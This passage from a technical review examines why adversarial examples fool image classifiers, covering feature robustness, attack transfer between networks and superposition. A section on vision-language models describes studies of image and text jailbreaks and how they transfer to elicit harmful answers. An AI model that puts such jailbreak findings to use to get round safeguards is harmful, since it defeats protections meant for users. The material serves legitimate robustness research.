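The same score is relevant to an old puzzle about images filtered through a robust network. If filtering removes the non-robust features, a network trained on the filtered images should be about as robust as the network that filtered them. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the network trained on filtered images kept 42.2 per cent accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent at 8/255 for the adversarially trained network.

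Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, had suspected that even the robustness measured at first was partly an illusion. They trained four small networks on filtered CIFAR-10 images. The networks kept between 7 and 53 per cent accuracy against PGD at 8/255, but no more than 0.4 per cent against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, some of which need no gradients. The networks had become extremely confident on nearly every image. When a network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so PGD has almost no gradient to follow. Adversarially trained networks were less confident and held up much better under AutoAttack.

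Li and colleagues objected that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without random flips and crops. At half the budget, 4/255, they measured 4.3 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack without this augmentation and 12.4 per cent with it. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the augmentation raised robust accuracy from 8.2 to 19.5 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues had reported a similar 21.9 per cent at the same L2 budget, so their original result was not just the product of a weak attack, although it doesn't extend to larger perturbations.

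Li and colleagues still concluded that robust features alone are not enough to make a model robust. A network trained on the filtered images by contrastive learning kept only 0.2 per cent accuracy under adversarial perturbations of size 4/255. They argued that some of the vulnerability must come from the model and that engineers need to address both the data and the model.

Crawford and colleagues expected attacks on a network trained on filtered images to leave the ensemble mostly unmoved, as would happen if the protection the network lacked were against model-specific flaws. But at 8/255, only 6.4 per cent of successful attacks scored below 0.05. This is weak evidence on its own, since PGD also produces few low scores at that budget on an ordinary network. In a more direct test, they used the new network itself as a filter. Images filtered through a robust network visibly resemble the image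 whose features they are meant to preserve, but images filtered through the new network mostly still looked like their unrelated starting images, as they do with an ordinary network. The new network apparently relied on non-robust features, even though its training images had been filtered through a robust one.

The entanglement of robust and non-robust features could explain this, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* tests this explanation. The researchers trained networks on fixed-target perturbed images, which teach a network to associate visible shapes with the wrong class, and then tested the networks on photographs filtered through a robust network. If only robust features survived the filter, accuracy should have been below chance. It was 11 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10, and 22 to 24 per cent on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11.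 Some fragile patterns must have passed through the filter along with the robust ones. The effect on CIFAR-10 is small, but a new network can rely more on such patterns if they help it fit its training images.

The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that training a network on images from a robust network isn't enough to make it robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the model that remains even when the features are robust, while Crawford and colleagues think the features don't stay robust when a new network learns from them. The second filtering favours Crawford and colleagues, but it relies on how a sample of pictures looks. A better test would be to measure the smallest change that alters shared features in these networks, as in the SAM experiment.

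### Shared features or shared flaws

The ensemble score depends on the assumption that networks from different random starts share features of the data but not flaws. Crawford and colleagues justify this with earlier findings that such networks learn very similar boundaries between classes, but those boundaries could also be wrong in similar places.

In the toy cat-and-dog example, every network trained on the same small set of photographs would rely on the useless pattern $v$, whatever its random start, so an attack through $v$ would get a high score. Nakkiran's ensemble has the same limitation, because his networks differed only in their random starts. His attack avoids anything they have in common, including overfitting to the shared training set. The score is therefore useful for finding accidents of a single training run, but it would count flaws from the data sample, the architecture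 or the training method as features, so the share of low scores may understate how much of the vulnerability comes from defects.

The opposite error is also possible. If a pattern does predict the label but only one network in five learns it, an attack on that pattern will barely change the ensemble's predictions. Crawford and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail where training runs differ a lot. Training a new network on the perturbed images doesn't fully solve this problem, since a network that tends not to learn a pattern from photographs may not learn it from perturbed images either.

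Still, this kind of training gives the best independent check on the score. A new network trained on PGD examples, which usually transfer, learns to classify ordinary photographs, while one trained on Nakkiran's examples, which don't transfer, learns almost nothing. A useless flaw shared by the networks could explain the transfer but not the accuracy on new photographs. However, the check shows only that transferable examples as a group contain predictive patterns. Some individual examples with high scores could still exploit a shared flaw.

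Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer well between architectures trained with labels but poorly to networks trained on the same images without them. This could mean either that each training method finds its own predictive patterns or that training with labels gives every such network the same flaw. An ensemble of networks trained with different methods on separate sets of photographs would rule out more of the shared flaws, but it would also miss more of the features that only some networks learn.

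Nakkiran concluded that both kinds of example are common and that the method of attack determines which kind you find. How often model-specific flaws appear by default also depends on the size of the perturbation allowed. Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to find them. In 2019, when the comparison was with PGD at 8/255, it was reasonable to infer that they hardly ever appear without it, which would support the mismatch reading. But at 1/255, half of the successful attacks that Crawford and colleagues measured were model-specific without any extra term. An engineer who needs protection only against the smallest changes may therefore get much of it from a smoother fit.

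## Transfer of attacks between models

Networks that differ only in their random initialization can share flaws as well as features, and attacks that exploit either will transfer between them. Researchers can narrow down the cause by testing the attacks on less similar models. Transfer to a model trained on different images rules out quirks of one training set as the cause, and transfer across architectures rules out flaws specific to one of them.

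Which wrong answer the second model gives also matters. An attack that fakes evidence for "dog" should make both models answer "dog", while an attack that only disrupts the second model could produce any wrong class. With ten classes, a disrupted model that picked a wrong class at random would match the first model's mistake one time in nine.

### The first measurements

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the second half. For each network, they computed the smallest changes to the test digits that made it misclassify them.

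These minimal changes hardly transferred. Those computed on A made C misclassify 5.9 per cent of digits, while random noise of the same strength made it misclassify 2.4 per cent. Szegedy and colleagues then kept the directions of the changes but raised their average strength from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the resulting error rates in per cent.

| Attack computed on | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
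|---|---|---|---|
| A (first half) | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| B (first half, other layer sizes) | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| C (second half, same layer sizes as A) | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| Random noise | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Sharing training digits increased transfer more than sharing a design did. Some of the transfer between A and B may therefore come from quirks of the digits they shared. The 43 per cent transfer from A to C can't come from such quirks, since those two networks had no training digits in common. But both halves of the training data came from the same collection, so both networks could have learned something peculiar to how people gathered and scaled those digits.

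Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that different models often agree on the wrong class for an adversarial example, which is hard to explain if each model has its own erratic boundary. They proposed that these networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier's weights are similar when it is trained on different subsets of the data, because the learning algorithm generalizes.

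To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep MNIST network and gave the altered digits to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain stored points. When both the deep network and the linear classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. For the RBF network the figure was 54.3 per cent, still about five times the rate expected by chance. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

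They also tested whether averaging many networks would cancel the quirks of each, but it barely did. An attack on one member of a group of twelve networks gave the group's combined answer an error rate of 87.9 per cent, and an attack on all twelve at once gave 91.1 per cent. These attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.25, a large amount, so the result doesn't rule out quirks of individual networks that smaller attacks might exploit.

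The linear account of transfer is closer to the mismatch reading than it first looks. If the weights are stable across models because they reflect evidence in the data, an attack along them imitates that evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the defect as the model responding too strongly to the imitation.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many independent directions lead to errors. They found a space of about 25 dimensions, a significant fraction of which two different models shared. Two random 25-dimensional subspaces among hundreds of pixel values would almost certainly have no direction in common, so the overlap must have a cause. But they also found that the models' decision boundaries lie close together in arbitrary directions, including harmless ones. An attack that crosses one boundary will often cross the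 other because the two are so close, whatever the reason for that closeness.

Transfer between large ImageNet models was less regular. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggested that the attacks that most reliably fool the network they were computed on may transfer worst, perhaps because they are too specific to that network. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 models in all 306 ordered pairs and found that transfer can be one-sided. Attacks computed on VGG-16, an older and simpler design, worked well on Inception-v2, but attacks in the other direction did not. Similarity between two models can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. Perhaps attacks on VGG-16 alter patterns that most networks use, while attacks on Inception-v2 also rely on patterns that few other networks use.

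### Learning from an attack and being fooled by it

If attacks transfer because models use the same predictive patterns, a design that readily learns those patterns should also be easy to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by attacking a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, to make a set of perturbed CIFAR-10 images with fixed wrong labels. They trained networks of five different designs on that set and tested them on ordinary photographs. They separately trained networks of the same five designs on the original images and measured how often attacks made against the ResNet-50 fooled these networks.

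The model designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by transferred attacks. This connects transfer to accuracy on new photographs, and a shared flaw that doesn't help classification can't produce that accuracy.

The evidence is limited, since it comes from five designs and attacks on one source network. The correlation could also partly reflect how much each design relies on fine detail, rather than whether it learns the same patterns as the ResNet-50. In the fixed-label set, the visible shapes suggest the wrong class, so a design that relies mainly on shapes will learn little about ordinary photographs. The same reliance might protect it from any faint perturbation. Repeating the comparison with several source networks would help separate these explanations, because a general reliance on shapes should make a design resistant to attacks from all of them,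 while shared patterns should increase transfer only between particular pairs.

### The same mistake or a different one

False evidence for one class explains why an attack causes two models to make the same mistake, but it doesn't obviously explain why one model answers "dog" and the other "frog". Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, measured how often each happens. They used images that both models classified correctly and attacks that fooled the first model, then recorded whether the second model gave the right answer, the same wrong answer or a different wrong answer.

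The researchers compared models of varying similarity on three ten-class image collections. Some pairs had different designs, some had the same design but different random starting weights, and some had the same starting weights and differed only in the random elements of training, such as the order of the images. They also tested attacks on earlier versions of the attacked network. They measured similarity by moving images along the attack direction and comparing the distance to each model's decision boundary.

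Most of the second model's failures were the same mistakes the first model made, and more similar models shared mistakes more often. The correlation between the rate of shared mistakes and the rate of all failures was above 0.99. Part of this correlation is automatic, because shared mistakes make up most of the failures.

Targeted attacks are more informative, because without a target, both models may classify an altered cat as a dog just because cats look like dogs. Waseda and colleagues removed most of this bias by choosing the target at random from the wrong classes. They attacked an 18-layer ResNet on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested the altered images on a VGG-16. Only 14.7 per cent of the examples that fooled the ResNet also fooled the VGG-16. In 63 per cent of those cases, the VGG-16 predicted the target class, compared with 11 per cent expected by chance, so most of the attacks that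 transferred carried specific evidence for the target.

The same pattern appeared, more weakly, among 100 similar-looking aircraft variants. When targeted attacks were transferred from the ResNet to the VGG-16, between 6 and 10 per cent of the wrong answers matched the target, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance.

On one dataset, even two networks with the same design and starting weights made different mistakes on about 20 per cent of examples from a targeted single-step attack. With larger perturbations, models made the same mistake more often, but the rate of different mistakes stayed constant or rose.

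Waseda and colleagues proposed that one perturbation can contain faint patterns from two classes, which two models weigh differently. To test this, they altered each training image so that one network would assign it to one randomly chosen class and a second network to another. On CIFAR-10, more than 90 per cent of the images fooled both networks as intended. The researchers then labelled the same images once with the first network's target classes and once with the second's, and trained new networks on each set. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10.

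| Attacked networks | Labels used | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Target for the ResNet-18 | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Target for the VGG-16 | 10.2 | 71.0 |
| Two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights | Target for the first | 50.1 | 54.1 |
| Two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights | Target for the second | 59.2 | 58.9 |

In most cases, new networks trained on a single set of images learned about both targets. The exception is the ResNet-18 that scored 10.2 per cent, which learned nothing from the patterns aimed at the VGG-16. That design may not pick up those patterns, or the training run may have failed.

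The experiment shows that one perturbation can contain patterns that predict two classes. But the researchers put both patterns there on purpose, so the experiment doesn't establish that models' mistakes differ for this reason when nobody intended them to. An attack might instead only weaken the evidence for "cat", so that each model predicts its own second choice. If the mismatch reading can explain both why models make the same mistake and why they make different ones, observing either does little to test it. Waseda and colleagues left open whether other mechanisms contribute.

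Attacking several models at once is a common way to improve transfer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes earlier work in which an image that fooled five models was more likely to fool a sixth. Waseda and colleagues repeated their targeted attack on the ResNet and a third network, a DenseNet-121, together. The number of examples that fooled the ResNet fell from 4,586 to 3,012, which suggests that the attack could no longer use patterns specific to the ResNet. Of the examples that still fooled it, 28 per cent made the VGG-16 choose the target class, up from 9 per cent. The number of different mistakes fell from 250 to 216, as the researchers had predicted. But as a share of the examples that fooled the ResNet, different mistakes rose from 5.5 to 7.2 per cent, so the prediction holds only for the raw count.

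Attacks that stop at the smallest successful change barely transferred. On CIFAR-10, they didn't even fool the same network as it was 20 training passes earlier. This agrees with the weak transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw before they strengthened their perturbations, and with the later finding that model-specific examples are most common when the allowed perturbation is small.

### Slightly robust source models

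If most attacks on ordinary networks rely partly on private patterns, attacks made on a source network with fewer such patterns should transfer better. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used as sources ImageNet ResNet-50s that others had adversarially trained to withstand perturbations of various L2 lengths. They attacked each one with 1,000 images, each aimed at a different random class, within an L∞ budget of 16/255.

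The table gives the percentage of images that other networks classified as the target. ViT and CLIP are transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions rather than ImageNet labels.

| Network tested | Ordinary source | Source trained at L2 length 0.1 | Source trained at L2 length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
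| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

An L2 length of 0.1 is tiny. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 pixel image by 16/255 gives a length of about 24, which is 240 times as large. Yet training against changes as small as 0.1 nearly doubled the transfer rate to VGG-16 and raised the rate to ViT more than eightfold. Transfer peaked at a length of about 0.1 for the convolutional networks (all but the last two in the table) and at larger lengths for the transformers. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, an earlier and smaller study by the same group, had found only a slight gain for untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer, but a large one for targeted attacks.

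Springer and colleagues attributed the peak in transfer success to the features each source network uses. A slightly robust network doesn't rely on the most fragile patterns, which few other networks share. A very robust network doesn't use many of the patterns that ordinary networks rely on, so attacks built on it don't alter those patterns. Against networks trained to withstand perturbations with an L2 length of 3, attacks from ordinary networks didn't transfer, and success rose as the source became more robust.

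They tested this explanation by attacking activations instead of labels. They altered one image until its activations in the source's second-to-last layer resembled those of an unrelated image. Then they measured how similar the two images' activations were in other networks, on a scale where 1 means the activations point in the same direction. In Xception, the similarity was 0.462 with an ordinary source, 0.594 with a source trained at length 0.1 and 0.404 with one trained at length 5. In ViT, it rose from 0.066 with an ordinary source to 0.206 at length 0.5, then fell to 0.086 at length 5.

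Only changes in similarity within a network are informative. CLIP's similarity was 0.529 even with the ordinary source, whose attacks almost never fooled it, so unrelated images probably produce fairly similar activations in CLIP. Still, similarity rose and fell with source robustness roughly as transfer did.

Springer and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks may have few features in common, and that attacks transfer between them through a small number of especially vulnerable features. This weakens but doesn't refute the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features. A few shared features are enough for some transfer, and the features that slightly robust networks learn can still be fragile at the usual perturbation budgets.

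The fragility explanation can also account for part of the result. Adversarial training with tiny perturbations removes many flaws specific to the source network, so an attack has to alter something that other networks also respond to. We can't determine from transfer alone whether the training removed useless quirks or predictive patterns that few other networks had learned.

### Image attacks on vision-language models

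A vision-language model takes an image and a text and answers in text. Attackers try to "jailbreak" such models, or get them to give harmful answers that their developers tried to prevent. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether images that jailbreak one model also jailbreak others. This tests transfer under conditions very different from classification, though the images aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, since there is no correct label to preserve.

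One study tested adversarial images on more than 40 vision-language models with public parameters. Every image succeeded against the model it was computed on, but almost none worked on another model. Transfer was no more likely when the two models shared an image-processing component or a language model. Computing the images against eight models at once didn't help either. In each of three such groups, the images succeeded against all eight models and failed against every model outside the group.

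Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models had identical starting weights and overlapping training data, an attack on one raised the harmfulness score of the other's answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent for the attacked model. Further training on the same data undid most of an image's effect on the model it was computed on, lowering the score to about 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without an attack. Attacks on eight close relatives of a model transferred well to it, unless that model had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

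Schaeffer and colleagues made a serious effort to find image attacks that transfer between models and mostly failed, though they didn't claim that such attacks are impossible. They tested open models available by 2024. Even so, the result counts against any general rule that models trained on similar data share their vulnerabilities.

### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that two models may give the same answers but represent the input differently internally. An attack on the input can therefore transfer, while an attack on one model's internal representation usually won't.

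They proved this for a simple case. The first model turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers $\phi(x)$, its representation, and multiplies them by weights $w$ to get a score. The second model uses the same numbers after an invertible linear transformation $Q$, with weights that compensate for it:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),\qquad \tilde f(x)=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big)=f(x)$$

Because $Q$ cancels, the two models give the same score for every input, including altered ones, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds δ directly to the representation, the first score changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. The changes are equal for every δ only if $w^{\top}Q=w^{\top}$, which an arbitrary transformation won't satisfy.

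Suppose two models each have two internal numbers. Model A stores its evidence for "cat" in the first number, and model B stores it in the second. Lowering the first number changes model A's answer but has no effect on model B, even though the two models give the same answer for every photograph.

Gupta and colleagues also calculated what share of the effect carries over to the second model if $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. The share averages zero, and the attack is as likely to help the second model as to harm it. The share's standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{H}$, or about 4 per cent with $H = 512$ internal numbers. At that size, the chance that at least a fifth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below 1 in 10,000.

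The first half of this proof assumes that the two models agree on all inputs, so they must also agree on adversarial examples. Trained networks agree on most ordinary photographs, but why they so often agree on altered ones too is an open question. Attacks designed not to transfer show that networks can agree on the originals and disagree on the altered versions. The second half of the proof explains why an attack on a representation can fail to transfer even when two models behave identically.

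To test the distinction on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 to about 95 per cent accuracy, varying only the random initialization. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single change that would make the networks classify all of them as another class. They applied some changes to the pixels and others to the activations of an internal layer, leaving the later layers to run as usual.

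The pixel attacks worked about as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly worse. The attacks on activations fooled the attacked networks but mostly failed on others. Of these, attacks on the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the networks' representations have diverged least there. Increasing the budget or the number of attacked networks did not make attacks on activations transfer.

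The budgets were very large, though, from 0.25 to 1.0 in L∞. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about eight times the usual 8/255. Changes this large are probably visible and could add robust evidence for the target class. The pixel results are therefore weak evidence about faint patterns, but they still contrast with the results for internal attacks.

In language models too, attacks on internal representations mostly failed to transfer, even between models with representations of the same size, while text attacks could transfer. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which a text attack computed on an open model raised the harmfulness score of several commercial models by around 24 per cent. They also computed text attacks on pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100 per cent and tended to be higher when the models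 shared a language model.

To explain why image attacks fail to transfer, Gupta and colleagues treat images as part of each model's private representation. The models they studied convert an image into internal activations and pass these to a language model originally trained on text, so altering the image changes the activations the language model receives. In support of this, they found that image attacks can transfer between models whose internal representations of images are geometrically similar.

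But vision-language models all take pixels as input, just as image classifiers do, so the distinction alone doesn't predict which image attacks will transfer. The mismatch reading suggests another reason, which neither study tested. Image classifiers learn from labelled photographs, so different classifiers can learn the same faint patterns that predict those labels. Ordinary training does little to teach a vision-language model to connect a faint pixel pattern with answering a harmful request. An image that triggers such an answer may have to exploit the particular way one model's components fit together.

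### When defects are shared

An attack may fail to transfer even if it exploits a useful feature rather than a flaw in the model. Waseda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tramèr and colleagues trained linear and quadratic classifiers on digits with an added XOR pattern. Such a pattern can be perfectly predictive, but it depends on whether two values differ, a rule that a quadratic classifier can use but a linear one can't. Tramèr and colleagues built attacks that fooled one kind of classifier and not the other, and suggested that attacks may fail to transfer when models learn different features.

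Successful transfer doesn't prove that a pattern is predictive. Some of what Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs could also transfer if the training method builds the same defect into every network. That defect could be excessive linearity, or interference between features stored in the same layer if different networks pack their features in similar ways.

Two models could choose the same wrong class because they share a training method, so their agreement doesn't show whether attacks transfer through predictive patterns or shared defects. Training new networks on the perturbed images gives better evidence, but researchers have mostly used this method to compare whole attack methods or whole network designs. A more precise test would sort the examples from a single attack by whether they fool an independently trained network, then train new networks on equally large sets of each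 kind. The networks trained on examples that transfer should classify ordinary photographs better than the others if transfer comes from predictive patterns, but no better if it comes mainly from shared defects.

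## What network internals show

If different networks pack features into their layers in similar ways, they could share a defect without sharing any fragile but predictive pattern. Some researchers therefore look for the cause of adversarial examples in a network's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute. Most of this work concerns superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

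### How small overlaps add up

In the usual model of superposition, each feature has its own direction in a layer's activation space. The layer's state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the current image. A $d$-dimensional space has room for at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so any further direction must overlap with some of the others. Such overlap is common in practice. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ResNet-18, which distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 numbers.

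To read feature $j$, a later layer projects the activations $h$ onto that feature's direction $v_j$:

$$v_j^{\top}h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,\big(v_j^{\top}v_i\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and every direction has length 1. The first term is the correct value. The sum is interference, and each active feature contributes to it in proportion to its overlap with $v_j$. The sum stays small on ordinary images because most features are absent from most images. A network can also remove small amounts of interference by subtracting a constant and applying a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

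Suppose 200 features each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.05, and the network subtracts 0.3 from the dog readout before the ReLU. A picture of a cat activates four of these features at strength 1. Their interference adds 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 to the readout, which is less than 0.3, so the ReLU returns zero. An attacker then raises all 200 features by 0.05. Each adds only 0.0025 to the readout, but together they add 0.5, so the ReLU returns 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the attacker had raised only the dog feature by 0.05, the ReLU would still have returned zero.

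Goodfellow and colleagues described the same addition of many small effects, but across pixels rather than stored features. This explanation assumes that a small change to the pixels can alter many features at once. Gorton and Lewis add that the error can grow from layer to layer, because false activations in one layer become the input to the next.

### Toy networks with 100 features

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes vulnerability in networks small enough for them to measure it exactly. Each network receives 100 numbers, one per feature, compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct the original 100:

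$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\top}h + b\big)$$

Each stored feature's column in $W$ has a length of about 1, so the sum of the squared entries of $W$, divided by 20, gives the number of features per dimension. A value above 1 means superposition. Since there are no classes, the attacker tries to make the reconstruction worse, changing the input by up to a tenth of the average input length.

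Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by changing how often each feature occurs. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so the network stores more of them. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. The correlation was about 0.99 for an attack derived directly from the weights.

Geometry alone predicts some of this rise. If 100 directions of length 1 are spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one direction with the other 99 add up to 4. Ignoring the ReLU, the strongest attack of a given Euclidean length then moves a readout $\sqrt{1+4}$, or about 2.2, times as far as it would without overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that Elhage and colleagues, who introduced these toy networks in 2022, measured an increase of more than threefold.

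The comparison is complicated because rarer features also change the inputs on which vulnerability is measured. Gorton and Lewis expected this to hide the effect rather than create it. They also ran the experiment in reverse, training networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. For the same data, these networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

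Vulnerability probably depends on how feature directions are arranged as well as on the number of features. It dipped where features formed pairs with opposite directions. In such a pair, raising one feature pushes the other's readout below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features adversarial training removes. In networks of the same size, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, with a thirtyfold difference in scale, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

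The design made this outcome likely. By a rough calculation, the attack's budget was five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, so no way of storing those features could have protected them. Still, the result suggests that reduced superposition may be a side effect of robustness rather than its source, because if adversarial training discards fragile features, the network has less to store. Interference probably still contributes independently, because adversarial training also removed features when all 100 were equally strong. Elimadi chose the range of sparsity in which that happened consistently.

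### Estimating features in real networks

Nobody knows the true list of features in a network trained on photographs, so researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns a long list of directions and reconstructs a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on 18-layer ImageNet networks that other researchers had adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately when using the same number of directions.

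Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer stored features should be easier to recover, and could think of no other cause. Shi and colleagues object that they didn't test for confounds. For instance, a robust network that ignores fine detail may have simpler activations, which would be easier to reconstruct regardless of superposition. Gorton and Lewis also admit that they can't directly change superposition in a real network. They could test whether robustness affects superposition but not the reverse, and they couldn't estimate how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition.

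Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active during an attack. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a single gradient-sign step raised it only to 128. They attribute the difference to PGD's greater strength. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports a similar result in a vision-language model, where attacks changed hundreds of features with no apparent connection to the attack's target.

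Attacks that exploit interference should activate many of an autoencoder's features. But the autoencoder might also activate many features because the attacked image produces activations unlike those it was trained on. Stevinson and colleagues partly addressed this concern by replacing one layer's activations in a CLIP image model with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model still misclassified 98 or 99 per cent of the attacked images with layer 2, 5 or 8 replaced, and 89 per cent with layer 11 replaced. The reconstructions therefore preserve most of what makes the attack work, although the check doesn't identify which features are responsible.

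The main evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They computed each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and counted "effective" features:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give $F = 4$. If one feature has 97 per cent of the activation and the other three have 1 per cent each, $F$ is only about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition.

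Bereska and colleagues tested several network designs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, $F$, while making the network more robust. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, it reduced $F$. They concluded that these results contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. The results do show that more robust networks don't always store fewer features. But $F$ measures how evenly a network uses its features, not how much their directions overlap. A network could store more features in an arrangement that is less vulnerable to attack, as some of Gorton and Lewis's toy networks seem to do.

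### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues derived the attack that interference should produce and compared it with the attack PGD finds. In their synthetic task, each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into fewer numbers than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. Because the labeling rule is known, they could verify that an attack left the correct label unchanged.

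Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_c$ the direction from which the network reads class $c$. Among all changes of a given Euclidean length, the one that most raises the score of a target class $t$ over the source class $s$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

The best attack from class $s$ to class $t$ changes each piece of evidence in proportion to how well its stored direction lines up with $w_t - w_s$, the difference between the directions along which the network reads the two classes. This holds even for evidence that concerns neither class. Suppose a network stores and reads each of three classes along the same direction in two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). If class 3 is at (0.71, 0.71), the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 is at (0.71, −0.71), the best attack lowers that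 evidence by 1.41 for every 1 that it moves the evidence for each of the other two. An attack of the same length then shifts the difference between the scores of classes 1 and 2 by 1.41 times as much as in the first case, although evidence for class 3 should have no bearing on which of those two scores is larger.

The cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) between PGD's changes and those given by this formula was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored zero. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula gives the gradient of the score difference in any linear network, with or without superposition. Shi and colleagues also caution that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

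The control experiments are better evidence. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented the classes as directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two hidden dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7 per cent for two classes to 11.1 per cent for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0 per cent for five classes to 33.5 per cent for twenty.

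Stevinson and colleagues also used the task to explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs varied independently, networks from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Linking the classes in pairs, so that evidence for both tended to appear together, raised transfer to 33 per cent. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and transfer reached 98 per cent. Two such networks may still use different internal coordinates, but this doesn't affect attacks on the input, as in the proof by Gupta and colleagues. In this task, networks can therefore share a storage defect because they learned from similarly correlated data.

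For photographs, the researchers inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores of a vision transformer. For each successful attack, they compared how far the altered pixels should push each class's score with the shift predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the source and target classes, where the two would have agreed automatically. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255.

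| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of the two lists | Accuracy without attack, per cent | Accuracy under attack, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
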